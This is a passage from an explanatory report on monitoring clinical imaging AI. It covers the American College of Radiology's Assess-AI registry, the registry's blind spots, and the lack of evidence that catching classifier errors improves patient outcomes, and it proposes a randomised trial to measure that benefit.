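The American College of Radiology introduced a registry called Assess-AI in late 2024. It compares the output of imaging AI with diagnoses that language models extract from anonymised radiology reports. It currently covers 12 uses, including bleeding in the head, pulmonary embolism and collapsed lung (American College of Radiology, 2026). The registry also monitors imaging equipment, protocols and software versions, and compares each site with national benchmarks and similar facilities (American College of Radiology, *Assess-AI FAQs*).

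This could help a hospital narrow down a cause. If the embolism tool missed more clots than usual at every site with a certain scanner, the scanner would probably be the cause, and a decline at all sites in the week of an update would suggest a problem with the update. But if the tool has the same weakness at every hospital, the benchmark includes that weakness and each site looks normal. The registry also has the same limits as the radiology reports it uses, so it doesn't catch clots that both the software and the radiologists overlook. Participation was still small when Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* reported that four health systems were fully live, with dozens more preparing to join.

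### Whether monitoring has helped patients

None of these monitoring studies tested prospectively whether finding a classifier's errors changed patients' treatment or health. Mansuri, Flanders and Fang, each with colleagues, analysed results retrospectively. Cook and colleagues intervened in a working clinic, and their monitoring restored the flow of scans to the nerve-fibre algorithm, but they did not measure the effect on patients.

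Their nearest figure is for an algorithm that outlines arteries of the head and neck. Specialists had the finished outline in a median of 19 minutes when the algorithm worked and 44 minutes when it failed and they had to start from scratch. The difference is staff time lost to a technical failure, and a wrong diagnosis could have far worse consequences for the patient.

Researchers could measure the benefit directly in a trial that randomly assigns hospitals using the same embolism tool to receive monthly results on its misses or to continue as before. They could then count the patients in each group whose clots were treated late. They would have to find those patients through later scans and medical records, because a clot that both the software and the radiologist missed would be in neither the hospital's monitoring data nor the FDA's database.
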